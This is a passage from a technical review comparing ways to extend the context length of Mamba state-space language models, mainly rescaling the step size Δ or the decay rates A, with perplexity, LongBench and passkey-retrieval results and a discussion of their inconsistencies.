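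They then gave each layer its own factor and tuned these factors on 20 sample texts of the target length, leaving all other weights unchanged. With this change, Mamba-1.4B had a perplexity of 4.81 at 32,000 tokens and 6.93 at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, perplexity fell from 46,592 to 5.72 for Mamba-130M and from 378 to 5.00 for Mamba2-780M. Average accuracy on seven LongBench tasks rose from 12.9 to 18.9 for Mamba-1.4B and from 10.9 to 16.9 for Mamba2-780M.

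Lu and colleagues point out that some layers' factors came out above 1, which lengthens the steps and speeds up forgetting, and that Azizi and colleagues do not explain why this helps. Such layers would be expected if the states were growing too large, but not if lost information were the only problem.

Passkey retrieval shows how much the channels differ. The test had 35 cases, one for each combination of seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and five positions of the passkey. With one factor per layer, Mamba-130M solved 22.8 percent of them. A factor for each position in the sequence gave 62.8 percent, and one for each channel gave 91.4 percent with fewer than half as many parameters. Fine-tuning all the weights for one epoch gave 71.4 percent. For Mamba-1.4B, channel factors scored 80.0 percent and full fine-tuning 82.8 percent, a difference of one test case.

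### Scaling A instead of Δ

Lu and colleagues argue that A is the better target. They reused MambaExtend's procedure but applied the learned factors to A. Under the exponential-Euler rule, the two interventions lead to these recurrences:

Δ scaled: h_t = exp(sΔ_t A) h_(t-1) + sΔ_t B_t x_t

A scaled: g_t = exp(sΔ_t A) g_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

The decay factors are identical. Scaling Δ also multiplies every input by s, while scaling A leaves the inputs alone. Because the recurrence is linear, a layer that starts from zero then has h_t = s g_t at every position. For the same s, both versions hold the same tokens in the same proportions, and the only difference is that scaling Δ makes the state's contribution to the output smaller by the factor s. (The skip connection does not change.)

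Scaling either Δ or A changes the size of the state for some inputs. Suppose s = 1/8 and the steps are short. If we scale Δ, a constant input still brings the state to its old level, but unpredictable inputs that average zero produce a state about a third of its usual size. If we scale A, the state grows to eight times its old level with a constant input and almost three times its usual size with the unpredictable ones. Which intervention works better should therefore depend on the input and on how well the later layers tolerate a weaker or stronger signal.

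This account predicts that the two methods perform about equally at the training length, where s can stay near 1, and may diverge in longer texts. Lu and colleagues report these perplexities on PG-19, with one factor per layer:

| Model | Scaled | 2K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | Δ | 4.69 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1648 |
| Mamba-1.4B | A | 5.31 | 4.13 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
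| Mamba-2.8B | Δ | 4.25 | 3.63 | 5.25 | 87.00 | 60.00 |
| Mamba-2.8B | A | 4.44 | 5.63 | 8.94 | 12.75 | 40.00 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | Δ | 4.34 | 3.44 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | A | 4.38 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

Mamba2-1.3B fits the prediction well. The two methods perform practically equally up to 8,000 tokens, and beyond that scaling A has a growing advantage. The Mamba-1 models fit less well, because scaling Δ works better up to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens before the order reverses. A change in output strength could have this effect, but the account does not predict the reversal.

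Calibration noise is another likely cause. For Mamba-2.8B with scaled Δ, perplexity falls from 87 to 60 when the text doubles in length. The value of 1,648 for Mamba-1.4B looks like a failed calibration, since Azizi and colleagues report 16.12 for their method with the same model, dataset and length. The table also does not allow a fair comparison with the unmodified models. Lu and colleagues list the original Mamba-1.4B at 9.67 for 2,000 tokens, about twice the perplexity of either calibrated version. Rescaling should gain very little at the training length, and Azizi and colleagues found almost no gain at that length on the Pile, so the rows may come from different evaluation procedures.

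Scaling A had a smaller advantage over scaling Δ in the other tests. On LongBench, Mamba2-2.7B scored 8.75 unmodified, 13.60 with scaled Δ and 14.98 with scaled A. On passkey retrieval, scaling A was nearly always better for Mamba-2, but scaling Δ was slightly better for the smaller Mamba-1 models.

The advantage in Mamba-2 is surprising if output strength is the only difference, because Dao and Gu added a normalization step near the end of the Mamba-2 block that should cancel part of the factor s. Lu and colleagues may have scaled log(A) instead of A, which could explain the advantage. Their figures label the scaled quantity log(A), the form in which Mamba's code stores the decay rates. Multiplying log(A) by 0.5 takes the square root of each rate, so rates of 1 and 16 become 1 and 4, and a rate of 0.25 rises to 0.5. This would fit their stated aim of "compressing large eigenvalues and inflating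 small ones", which multiplying all rates by one constant cannot achieve. If they did scale log(A), they also changed the relative speeds of different heads, and the relation h_t = s g_t no longer holds.

A cleaner experiment would multiply A by s and the state's output by a second learned factor r. Setting r = 1 gives plain scaling of A, and r = s gives scaling of Δ. If the learned r were far from both 1 and s, neither method would give the right output strength.

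Lu and colleagues also tried constant factors of 2 and 3, which should make the model forget faster if they multiply A directly. With a constant factor on A, Mamba2-1.3B had a perplexity of 11.1 at 2,000 tokens and 13.2 at 64,000, compared with 9.5 and 1,479 for the unmodified model. A shorter memory would produce this pattern of slightly worse results on short texts and stable results on long ones, so excessive forgetting is probably not the main reason for the unmodified model's high perplexity at 64,000 tokens.

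### Fixed lengths and newer models

LongMamba looks up its filter limits by text length, and MambaExtend needs a separate calibration for each length. *Mamba Modulation* uses the same kind of calibration for A. A user must therefore know roughly how long the text will be. A setting for long texts can also harm performance on short ones. In Mamba-1.4B, scaling A by a constant factor lowered perplexity from 444 to 114 at 64,000 tokens but raised it from 9.7 to 44.7 at 2,000.

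*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in an image reconstruction task designed to test length generalization, which suggests that the problem is not specific to language. Mamba adapted to the lengths it saw in training and did not learn a procedure that works at any length. Variants that adapt to the input length reduced the trade-off. A rough estimate of that length may be enough, since Mamba performed well over a range of lengths.

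The choice between scaling Δ and scaling A should matter more in Mamba-3, which is newer than the four repair methods. Both input weights of its exponential-trapezoidal rule contain Δ_t as a factor, so scaling Δ would again make the state smaller by s. But Mamba-3 also rotates the state by Δ_t θ_t. With s = 1/8, the half turn it uses for parity would become a turn of 22.5 degrees, and the model would no longer compute parity correctly. Scaling only A_t would slow the decay and leave the angles unchanged. Testing parity on long sequences would therefore distinguish the two interventions much more clearly than measuring perplexity does.

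### Small steps and unimportant tokens

Two results support using Δ_t as an importance score. DeciMamba's selection beat random selection, and Ben-Kish and colleagues found that the step sizes in layer 16 of their fine-tuned Mamba-130M clearly mark the position of the passkey. But this signal became noisy after about 10,000 tokens, so the score is least reliable in long texts, where pruning is most needed, unless earlier pruning has already kept the sequence short.

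A small Δ_t is good evidence that one channel changes little at that token, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't need the token. This is because a large B_t or x_t can make up for a small step, and a channel with long memory needs small steps at almost every token, including those it stores.

As in the previous section, averaging step sizes over channels hides changes in the channels with small steps. A tenfold rise in one of them, from 0.0005 to 0.005, changes the average far less than a 1 percent rise in 99 local channels with steps near 0.1. In Mamba-2, the average can also change when the recurrence doesn't, because rescaling a head's A and B_t can offset a change in the level of its Δ_t.

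LongMamba avoids both problems by comparing each step only with other steps in the same channel. It scores 17.33 on LongBench-E, against 13.38 for DeciMamba, which is consistent with an advantage for this approach, as is the success of MambaExtend's channel factors. However, LongMamba also leaves the local channels and the later layers with the full text, so the difference can't be attributed to the within-channel comparison alone. To test that comparison separately, one could keep DeciMamba's procedure and number of tokens but rank tokens by Δ_t relative to each channel's typical step, counting only channels with long memory.
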